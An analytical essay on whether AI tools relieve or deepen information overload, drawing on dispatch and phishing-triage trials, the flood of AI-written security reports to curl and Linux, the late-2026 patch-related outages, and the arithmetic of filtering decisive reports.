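
Suppose a river floods a town at night, and 12 items reach the county's emergency operations center within ten minutes. The table shows what an AI system could do with them.

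| Items | What the AI system does | Explanation it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two callers and the police report water over Mill Bridge | Merges the three into one entry | Volume |
| A substation fails at 2:02; three waterworks alarms follow at 2:03; the hospital reports weak taps | Links all five to the power failure | Context |
| Police say the bridge is closed; an ambulance crew says it has just crossed | Flags the contradiction | Context |
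| Three residents ask about sandbags and schools | Answers them and keeps a record | Volume |
| All 12 items | Writes a short summary with links to its sources | Both |
| The commander asks how long the hospital's water will last | Searches the reports and the hospital's emergency plan | Context |

The link to the power failure is probably the most valuable, because it changes what the commander does. Someone who saw only the hospital's report might send a plumber, when the pumps need a generator. To make the link with confidence, the system needs utility maps showing that the pumps draw their power from that substation and that the hospital is on the same water main. Without them, it can only report that the pumps stopped a minute after the power did.

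A merged entry should list its original sources, because several messages may repeat one observation, as with the levee reports. The reports about the bridge may disagree only because the ambulance crossed shortly before the police closed the road. The system should therefore show when each report was made and let someone call the ambulance crew.

In three sentences, the summary could state that a power failure has probably stopped both waterworks pumps, that the hospital is losing water pressure, and that the police and an ambulance crew disagree about Mill Bridge. An officer who takes a minute per item would need 12 minutes to read the whole batch. Reading the summary and opening the four most important sources might take five minutes. If the officer feels obliged to check all 12 items anyway, the summary adds to the reading time.

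How much people need to check depends on how good the summaries are. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. In that study, summaries that an AI system wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote summaries with the AI system, the work could take less effort and the summaries were easier to read.

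An AI system that answers questions on demand takes up nobody's attention until somebody asks one. It can also show what the reports leave out. If none of them gives the level in the hospital's water tank, the commander knows to phone the hospital and ask.

### Emergency calls and dispatch

Most published results on such systems are either developers' expectations or accuracy scores, which measure how often the system labels items correctly. Neither is evidence that people make better decisions with the system than without it, and only a few trials have tested whether they do.

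The best trial in an emergency service took place in Sweden. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where several patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. From February 2021 to December 2024, dispatchers at two centers pressed a button to compare the waiting patients. The software randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed no prediction. The researchers then used the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded to check whether the sickest patient had been sent an ambulance first.

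Dispatchers put the sickest patient first in 68.3% of the 660 situations with a prediction and in 62.5% of the 585 without one. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct. The dispatchers' margin over chance was nearly twice as large with a prediction, at 12.6 percentage points instead of 6.8. They also decided faster with one, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The main result is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning their estimates of missing data could put it on either side of the threshold.

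The trial is evidence that software can improve triage when resources are short, but it is a limited test of information overload. The average situation involved about two patients, all of them low priority, and the shortage was of ambulances rather than time to read. The software also resembled older automation, since it processed the nurses' notes by counting words and pairs of words. A language model that could interpret the notes might do better, but the trial did not test one.

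The wider research on AI in dispatch is thin. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies from January 2021 to August 2026. Eleven built a model from past records, but none of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Two were randomized trials, one of them apparently the Swedish trial, and together they showed no consistent improvement. Only two of the 18 used large language models as their main method.

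Emergency call centers are adopting AI, mostly for routine work. In a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, *Survey*, 2026). Respondents thought it should start with tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. Some short-staffed centers already use AI for non-emergency calls (Iowa Public Radio, *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers*, 2026). Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is phasing it in for the same purpose, with support for several languages (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

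Having AI handle a call from start to finish is the most direct remedy for high call volume, because no call-taker has to read or hear anything. But these deployments are better evidence that managers expect a benefit than of how large it is.

There is even less evidence from emergency operations centers. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but that experts believe many do anyway. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools to emergency managers for tasks such as assessing flood damage and coordinating resources. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate AI-made graphic of the wind risk. Bans may make the tools harder to evaluate, since staff who break the rules have little reason to report how well the tools worked.

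### Security operations centers

The most developed evidence comes from computer security. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts handle tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction are real intrusions. These alerts are similar in number to plant alarms, but the analyst often has to search several systems to find out what one means.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or money). Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 received them in random order. Another 59 first received the emails the agent considered malicious, without knowing that an AI agent had set the order. The remaining 56 received the emails in the same order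 and also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.

All the analysts read the whole queue. Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had read only the emails the agent judged malicious, which is how the product normally works. The results depend on how common malicious emails are and how good the agent is.

| Malicious share | Agent's accuracy | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control | Share of gain from shorter queue |
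|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Perfect | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | Perfect | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The low share of malicious emails in the original sample, 11 of 93, helps explain the largest gain. If an agent correctly removes the other 82, every remaining email is malicious, so an analyst finds about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email read. The benefit shrinks as malicious emails become more common because there are fewer harmless ones to remove.

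Bono separated the effect of a shorter queue from that of the agent's explanations by comparing the two groups with the same order. The shorter queue accounted for about four-fifths of the gain in every case. This supports the volume explanation, but the emails were unrelated and had no common cause to find, so an AI system that connects items had little chance to help. The same test with a batch of related alerts might produce a different split.

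Microsoft was testing its own product, and the full benefit requires letting the agent close emails without a person reading them. With the 80% agent, analysts would have caught about the same share of malicious emails as the control group, within the margin of error. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were more likely to miss a malicious email the agent had wrongly cleared.

Banstola and colleagues tested AI help with context more directly, but without a control group. Experienced analysts at the university could use the researchers' AI system during the last four months of the study. The system searched the center's records and drafted a report for each alert. Six analysts used it on the 108 alerts the researchers examined.

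The analysts kept all or part of the system's draft for 91% of the alerts but agreed with its verdict for only 67%. Most of the disagreements involved the 40 alerts that the system labeled uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a type of connection that students often set up on their own devices. The system had collected the right records and supplied much of the context, but it lacked information about what was normal on that campus, which the analysts supplied from memory.

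The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers compared logged times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the system and may have chosen the ones that suited it.

Adding screenshots of the original pages made analysts much more willing to use the system. When it first reported its findings as text, they used it on only three alerts in over four weeks, even though the text was correct, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. In the nine weeks after the researchers added the screenshots, analysts used it on 105 alerts. An officer reading a summary during an alarm flood would also need a quick way to check it. If checking a claim takes as long as finding it, the AI system saves no time, so direct links to the evidence are a large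 part of the benefit.

Commercial claims need more caution. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts in simulated investigations worked 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate with a tool from the company Dropzone AI. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025) presents the report as joint work with Dropzone. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives scores of 97% with the tool against 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% against 81% in the other. These gains of 11 and 4 percentage points are much smaller than the headline accuracy figure, so the increase in speed seems more believable than the increase in accuracy.

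Analysts who are free to use AI as they like often ask it for context. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, describes 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months. They mainly used it to make sense of data and made the high-stakes decisions themselves. This pattern suggests what analysts find useful, but not whether the answers improved their decisions.

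Many other papers report only accuracy. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025), an AI system identified threats correctly 93.7% of the time. At that rate, a center with 20,000 alerts a day would get about 1,260 wrong answers daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on which alerts the system gets wrong and how well tired analysts would have done with the same alerts.

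### Control rooms and disaster messages

AI assistants seem well suited to control rooms, where accidents have often happened because nobody connected separate readings. At Three Mile Island, an assistant that repeatedly checked for a single fault that could explain all the readings might have suggested the leak, although its data would also have included the misleading valve light.

In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) plan an AI assistant for the operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. When part of the detector sends poor data, operators have to work out whether the cause is a brief communication fault, a wrong setting or broken hardware. The assistant would group related anomalies into incidents and answer questions using approved manuals and records of past problems.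 Each answer would show its source document and how recent that document is. At first, the assistant would not be able to operate any equipment.

The researchers plan to compare how long operators take to diagnose faults with and without the assistant, and to ask them about workload, time pressure and trust. Until they publish results, the proposal shows only what developers hope to achieve.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working demonstration at Texas A&M University that uses electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A language model turns sensor readings and simulation results into plain-language analysis and safety advice. A separate model forecasts temperatures with a typical error of 1.42°C, but an operator with excellent forecasts could still misunderstand a fault.

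AI tools for sorting disaster messages are at about the same stage. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a language model that sorts social media posts by type of event, whether they contain useful information, and the kind of humanitarian need. The researchers tested it on posts that people had already labeled, but nobody has used it in an active disaster. Bo Li, who leads the work, hopes to turn it into an AI agent that emergency staff can ask questions.

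Sorting posts into categories would help a rescue team find requests for rescue, much as Louisiana's map of 911 calls did after Katrina. It would be less useful for recognizing that ten of those requests come from one building, because the system would have to compare posts with one another, which is harder than labeling each one correctly.

### Preparing the tools early

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, wants people to build AI reasoning tools before the most dangerous period of AI development. One hope in its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is that AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people understand rapidly changing situations.

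The argument depends on timing. Companies will probably build many useful tools eventually, but Forethought expects them to leave gaps, and thinks determined people could get some tools built months or even years sooner. During rapid progress, a delay of a few months could mean that a protective tool arrives after the danger it addresses. For example, an assistant for handling an AI crisis is of little use to a government that starts buying it after the crisis has begun.

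Forethought suggests that an AI system could compare each new piece of information with everything in a shared database and highlight where people might need to rethink their strategy. In the flood example, the substation report would prompt the system to revisit the hospital's complaint. This would supply missing context, and it would also reduce volume if the system interrupted people only when something important had changed.

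Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes tools that people would consult when they needed them. Users could ask for a forecast as easily as they search the web, or explore the likely results of a decision before making it. During an AI crisis, officials might ask what would happen if they shut down a data center, without reading analyses of every other option.

Forethought doesn't treat people's attention as the main constraint. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it expects the growing bottlenecks to be computing power, adoption and trust, and the difficulty of telling whether an answer is good. It comes closest to discussing attention in the 2025 article, where it suggests that negotiation tools could relieve "bandwidth issues" when time is short and many parties are involved. It also advises people to plan for a world in which AI makes cognition abundant. That advice leaves out an important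 step, because the extra analysis helps only if somebody has time to use it or trusts an AI system to act on it.

### Routine trials and real crises

Nearly all the trials cover routine work. The phishing emails were ordinary, the university's analysts handled everyday alerts, and the Swedish patients were low priority. In a crisis, events are unfamiliar, people are tired, and the reports may be unlike any the AI system has handled.

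Forethought answers that people prepare through routine use. Even imperfect early versions can familiarize people with a tool and give developers feedback from real work. The university's experience supports this, since the researchers learned how much the screenshots mattered only because analysts refused to rely on the text. Discovering this during a major attack would have been much worse.

Another answer is that help with routine items frees people for the unusual ones. In the earlier example of a dam failure, one officer needed three hours to clear a backlog of 90 reports. Suppose an AI system could handle 40% of the ordinary reports that arrived after the burst, but none from the burst. The backlog would still reach 90, but the officer would clear it in a little over two hours. If the system could also handle 40% of the reports in the burst, the backlog would reach only 42 and take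 an hour to clear.

These answers are good reasons to introduce the tools early, but they are less convincing about whether an AI system would correctly interpret an unprecedented event. The university's system had trouble without local knowledge, and in a new kind of crisis the center's staff may lack that knowledge too. Emergency managers could test this by repeating an exercise like Kitsap County's simulated earthquake and giving the AI system to only half the teams.

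## The case that AI would deepen overload

The Swedish dispatchers and the analysts in the phishing trial used AI to sort messages that other people had sent, but the senders can use AI too. If every agency in a disaster uses it to send longer and more frequent reports, an emergency operations center could fall further behind, even with a good AI system of its own.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

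Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report and a commander takes ten minutes to read and assess it. In an eight-hour day, the analyst writes eight reports, which take the commander 80 minutes, so one commander can keep up with six analysts. Now suppose AI cuts the analyst's work to five minutes a report. The analyst can send 96 reports a day, which would take 16 hours to assess, so one analyst could keep two commanders busy full time. In the earlier backlog arithmetic, arrivals have grown twelvefold and the handling rate has not changed.

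Few analysts have 96 things a day worth telling a commander. When a report took an hour to write, analysts had a reason to leave out the minor ones, which also spared the commander from reading them. An analyst who spends only five minutes on a report may send it even if it is barely useful, because someone else spends the ten minutes it takes to read.

Agencies face the same temptation to send more. One utility may well be more helpful if it sends 20 pages of analysis instead of two. But if 15 agencies do this, the center receives 300 pages instead of 30, and no single agency can reduce the total much by sending less. Louisiana's situation report grew to 75 pages after Katrina, when people wrote it without AI.

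AI also removes some of the shortcuts readers use to judge a message. Vague, clumsy writing used to be a fair sign of weak work, and specific details a fair sign that the writer had looked into the matter, because details took effort to supply. AI can produce fluent prose and plausible details whether or not the claim is sound, so readers have to check the substance every time.

This argument has had a large test in software security. In 2026, AI tools became very good at finding security flaws, and people used them to send reports to developers everywhere. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg points out that dealing with the flaws may take longer than finding them, and it may be longer still before users install the corrected version.

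### The reports sent to curl

Stenberg founded and leads curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. Manufacturers build it into phones, cars, televisions and printers, and in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw can report it to a team of seven, according to Pinggy, a networking company. Until early 2026, curl had a bug bounty, which paid people for finding real flaws.

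During 2025, worthless AI-written vulnerability reports became a serious burden for the curl team. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that cited a nonexistent function, described a crash that does not happen and included invented output from a debugging tool. Such output used to be good evidence that someone had made the program fail. Pinggy reports that fewer than 5% of submissions were confirmed flaws, and that in July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", reports that look professional but describe nothing real. On those figures, roughly three-quarters were neither slop nor confirmed flaws, and the team had to read those too.

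Stenberg ended the bounty on February 1, 2026, and moved the reports to another website. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) admits that the move was a mistake. The team returned to its old platform on March 1, still without rewards, and reports then arrived faster than ever. Nearly all of their writers had used AI, but almost none of the reports were slop.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as security flaws |
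|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One every four or five days | About 15% |
| 2025 | One every two days | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15–16% |

The frequencies for 2024 and 2025 are approximate because they come from Stenberg's comparison of those years with May 2026. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but AI models were also improving, so it is hard to say which improved quality more.

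The better reports took more work than those about made-up functions, which can be dismissed much faster. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all this with the person who reported it. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing an issue takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer, although the fix itself is usually quick. If one report arrived every day and each took a working day, the work would fill seven working days a week.

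The number of reports that described no security flaw rose even as the quality of reports improved. In 2025, one report arrived every two days, and about 95% described no security flaw. In spring 2026, one arrived every day, and about 85% described none, so there were nearly 80% more such reports per day. Stenberg's weekly email of April 11 describes a typical week, with seven reports and one confirmed flaw. Many of the reports without a security flaw in this period described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

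By late May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on these reports. His wife had raised concerns for the first time about his hours, which were already about 50 a week in normal times. In his weekly email of June 12, he counted 18 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release.

### A month off and a batch of 45

The team stopped accepting reports of security flaws throughout July. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the same months that the developers felt immediate relief and went back to improving the program. As far as they knew, nothing bad happened, although Stenberg concedes it is too early to tell whether attackers benefited.

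An emergency operations center cannot close for a month. The break suggests that most of the reports were not urgent, but nobody can tell which ones are urgent without assessing them. In mid-September, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanning tool reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours. If the report had arrived in July, it might have waited for weeks.

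From October 26, curl asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the flaws. The team could not ignore minor flaws altogether, because curl belongs to the international program that gives each publicly known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. If curl refuses to number a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will number it.

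Then came the largest single delivery. Curl had asked to join Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to search important open-source programs for flaws. On November 5, it sent an email with 45 claimed security flaws and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg spread the 45 over several days to soften the effect on the team, which reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
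| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one had the problem backwards. If the developers had followed its advice, they would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) needed the security team's attention. Part of that gap arose because the curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. But Stenberg sees the same weakness in AI reports generally. The tools try combinations of settings that real applications are unlikely to use, then treat whatever goes wrong as a danger. Somebody who knows how people use curl has to correct this.

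Curl's trouble therefore fits both explanations of overload. The team gets too many reports, and each one is slow to handle because the AI tool lacks a piece of context. The university security center had the same difficulty when its AI system lacked information about which connections were normal on campus.

The length of AI reports adds to the burden. They run to hundreds of lines, often repeat themselves and are long even when the problem is simple. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph written by a human, partly as a test, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it. This partly restores the cue that polished prose removed.

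### Linux, Microsoft and 100,000 flaws

Curl could be unusual, since it is very widely used but has a small team. In April, Stenberg informally asked other open-source developers whether they saw the same trend. People from 27 other projects, including the Firefox browser and the Python programming language, said they did, though developers who had not seen it had less reason to answer.

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and many devices. Its developers received five to ten security reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). That is at least an elevenfold increase. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Each kernel release had about 500 numbered flaws for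 several years, but the count then rose to about 1,000 and later passed 1,500. Most of the flaws were minor or affected obsolete parts of the code.

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one day each month. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), citing The Register, reports that the July 2026 release fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time. The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* describes a later release with nearly 1,000 fixes, 121 of them for critical flaws. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of about 1,400 fixes for October, up from about 170 a year earlier. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 for November.

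Hendrix and Faler, again citing The Register, report that the number of flaws disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. That is about 315 a day. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need more than five hours a day just to learn what had been disclosed.

Only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws were known to have been exploited in real attacks, according to a count by Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since victims do not detect or report every attack. Even so, attackers used few of the flaws, and a company deciding what to fix first could not know for certain which ones.

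### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A software flaw remains dangerous until people install a corrected version. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the several steps that follow, up to and including installation.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | One AI scan of a large business program cost $315 |
| Assessing | At 30 minutes each, that scan's 3,560 findings would take 1,780 hours |
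| Fixing | Developers rewrote most of the corrections that AI proposed for curl |
| Releasing | Curl's severe flaw took 29 days from report to release, on a shortened schedule |
| Installing | Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 staff |

Stenberg quotes the scan as an example from Contrast Security, which puts the cost of assessment at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast sells software security products, so it had a reason to pick a striking case. But the example allows half an hour per finding, while curl's team needs hours or days, so the estimate may be low for difficult flaws. The scan also labeled 1,000 of its findings as high severity, so many that the label does little to shorten the search, as at Milford Haven.

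The severe curl flaw illustrates why the later steps are slow. The team could have published a fix within days, but it wanted to follow its procedures and avoid introducing new mistakes, so it shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. The October 14 release also fixed 21 other flaws. Device makers and companies then had to put the new version into their own products, which can take even longer.

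Speeding up one step moves the queue to the next. If AI assessed every reported flaw immediately, developers would have more fixes to write. If AI wrote those as well, every bank and airline would have more to test and install. Testing is the step people are most tempted to skip, because attackers can read the announcement of a flaw and use AI to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix.

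### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

In mid-November 2026, a run of outages hit American institutions within about a week. Many people blamed hurried security patches. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told reporters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing, although many other programs depend on the parts they change. In Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, but not the systems that the patch affects.

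The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it varies a lot between outages.

| Outage | Cause given | Support for the hurried-patch explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A hidden defect from a July update | Weak |
| US air traffic, November 13 | Router and fiber-optic line faults | None |
| Several large banks | Hurried patches | Secondhand |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hurried patches | Secondhand |

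Microsoft's email service failed because of a dormant defect from a July update, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Microsoft's incident report of November 20 (2026) says that planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams and the North American peak together exposed the defect. The maintenance and the traffic shift are routine, and Microsoft says its servers would have coped without the defect. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the loss of capacity at 14%. It is unclear whether the July update was a security patch. If it was, the outage could be a delayed effect of the flood, but nobody had rushed the update out that week.

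The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for almost five hours after 17 of its 22 regional control centers became unstable. The agency blames the bad installation of a new router, and its finding also involves a flaw in a fiber-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames two incompatible types of router, a problem made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fiber. The company says this flooded the network with messages (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The contractor and the agency each have an interest in how blame is divided, but neither account involves a security patch.

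Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that, in private talks with members of Congress, bank executives and the NSA had blamed hurried fixes. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, separately linked botched patches to both outages. Like the levee reports, these two accounts may share a single origin. The banks and the NSA are well placed to know what went wrong, but they may also prefer to blame the speed of AI rather than their own testing.

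Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on November 18 that there was no sign the outages were related. Several organizations could still have made similar mistakes independently under the same pressure to patch quickly. Experts were already calling patches a likely major factor in the outages as a group that day, but neither Microsoft's full report two days later nor the FAA's explanation on December 1 supports that view. Patches were probably a factor in some of the outages, but the public record does not yet show how many.

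A much graver dispute about speed concerns a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the military used Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is more than one every 90 seconds, although many people presumably worked in parallel. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. If the officials are right, targets arrived faster than people could check that the intelligence was current. But old intelligence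 can also mislead a slow and careful planner, so until the findings come out, the case is weak evidence about speed.

### What the flood was good for

The strongest reply to this argument is that the flaws were real. AI did not put them into the software, and attackers with the same tools could have found them first. By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 flaws that year, Stenberg writes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. In April, he had expected about 50 for the whole year. With fewer reports, the team would have had calmer months, but curl would have been less secure.

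Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but better than a collapse. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official and now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Her firm has a stake in AI doing well, but the severe curl flaw illustrates her point, since developers fixed it before publishing the details.

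Some of the reports also led to lasting improvements. Kernel developers deleted old drivers and an entire subsystem for an obsolete kind of telephone connection that had contained dozens of flaws. Removing code that few people need is like removing a useless alarm, because it prevents future reports as well as resolving the current ones.

It is harder to judge whether AI can take over the slower steps, though it already helps with verification. AI reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, so developers don't have to build one. Producing it used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. Curl also uses AI tools to review its own new code, which should stop some flaws before anyone has to report them.

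Fixing the bugs has gone less well. Several findings in the November batch came with proposed fixes. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to study the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He also warns that AI tools sometimes suggest fixes that are incomplete or introduce new bugs. Whenever curl announces a fix, people immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby, so a fix can lead to more reports.

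Sorting is the weakest point so far. To get a gain like the one in the phishing trial, curl's team would have to let an AI tool decide which reports are not security flaws, and the scanner did this badly. However, it rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity and the other as medium, so it raised no false emergency.

The flood may also be temporary. A program has a limited number of old flaws, and Steinhauer expects discoveries to peak and then decline as developers fix them. In November, The Register reported that Torvalds saw signs of a peak. Stenberg is more doubtful. If the tools were close to finding every flaw, they would soon find only recent ones, but by spring the average age of the flaws found in curl had not begun to fall. In October, he expected no relief for several months.

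A fast AI crisis would lack this natural limit, because each new event gives every agency more to analyze, and AI can produce forecasts and scenarios for as long as anyone asks. Developers could also fall weeks behind without much harm, since most of the flaws were minor and attackers never used many of them. Officials with a few hours to decide could not catch up later. However, an emergency operations center has more authority over the agencies that report to it than curl's developers have over strangers on the internet. It can tell each agency how often to report and at what length, if somebody sets those rules before the crisis starts.

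## Whether a filter can keep the few reports that matter

People who expect AI to ease information overload and those who expect AI to worsen it agree that, in a large crisis, someone or something has to discard most of the messages before a decision-maker sees them. They disagree about whether an AI system can do this without discarding the one report that would have changed the decision.

A filter can miss an important item, or it can raise a false alarm by passing on an unimportant one. Making the filter stricter reduces false alarms but increases misses, so reducing both requires a filter that is better at telling important items from unimportant ones.

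### A filter that keeps 99% of what matters

Suppose 10,000 reports reach an emergency operations center in a day, and five are decisive, meaning they would change what the commander does. An AI filter passes 99% of decisive reports and 2% of the rest. On average, it passes 4.95 decisive reports and about 200 others, so the staff get about 205 reports, of which about 2.4% are decisive.

That share is low, but higher than the 0.05% before filtering. At a minute per report, one officer could read the 205 reports in under three and a half hours, whereas all 10,000 would take nearly a week of nonstop reading.

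The chance that the filter keeps all five decisive reports is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of losing at least one. This assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that missing one report doesn't change the filter's chance of missing another.

If the staff have time for only 50 of the 205 reports and pick them at random, they have about a one in four chance of reading no decisive report. They could instead use a stricter filter that passes 90% of decisive reports and 0.45% of the rest.

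| Filter and readers | Decisive reports read, on average | Chance that at least one goes unread |
|---|---|---|
| 99% filter, staff read all 205 | 4.95 | 5% |
| 99% filter, staff read 50 at random | 1.2 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% filter, staff read all 50 | 4.5 | 41% |

With the stricter filter, staff read nearly four times as many decisive reports, even though the filter misses ten times as many. The right setting therefore depends on how much staff can read. Ranking the 205 reports and reading from the top has much the same effect as a stricter filter if the ranking is good. Neither method removes the 41% risk, which comes from having time to read only 50 reports.

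### Misses with a common cause

It is optimistic to assume that the filter misses each report independently, because all five decisive reports might come from dam workers who use a technical term it doesn't recognize. In the extreme case, the filter either keeps all five or loses all five. The chance of losing at least one then falls from 5% to 1%, but the chance of losing all five rises from one in ten billion to one in 100. The second change matters far more if any one of the five reports would have alerted the commander.

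AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. All the models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each of the 15 had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, they would all have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

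*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in larger collections of models, and also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. A center that wants two filters would probably choose the two most accurate, whose errors would tend to overlap more. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test in which 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

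The 160 exam questions are a reason to expect that every available model would miss some of the same reports. Exam questions are not crisis reports, though, and some of the 160 may have had wrong answer keys.

### The silent alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 of the 126 people aboard died. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm, which warns everyone aboard, had been on an "inhibited" setting. Detectors still reported gas or fire to a control panel but did not set off the alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered this about a year earlier. He was told that managers did not want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m.

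Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed that this was unsafe. It said that the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, and that people on the bridge monitored them and sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. It also argued that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. Fox News notes that Williams was suing the company.

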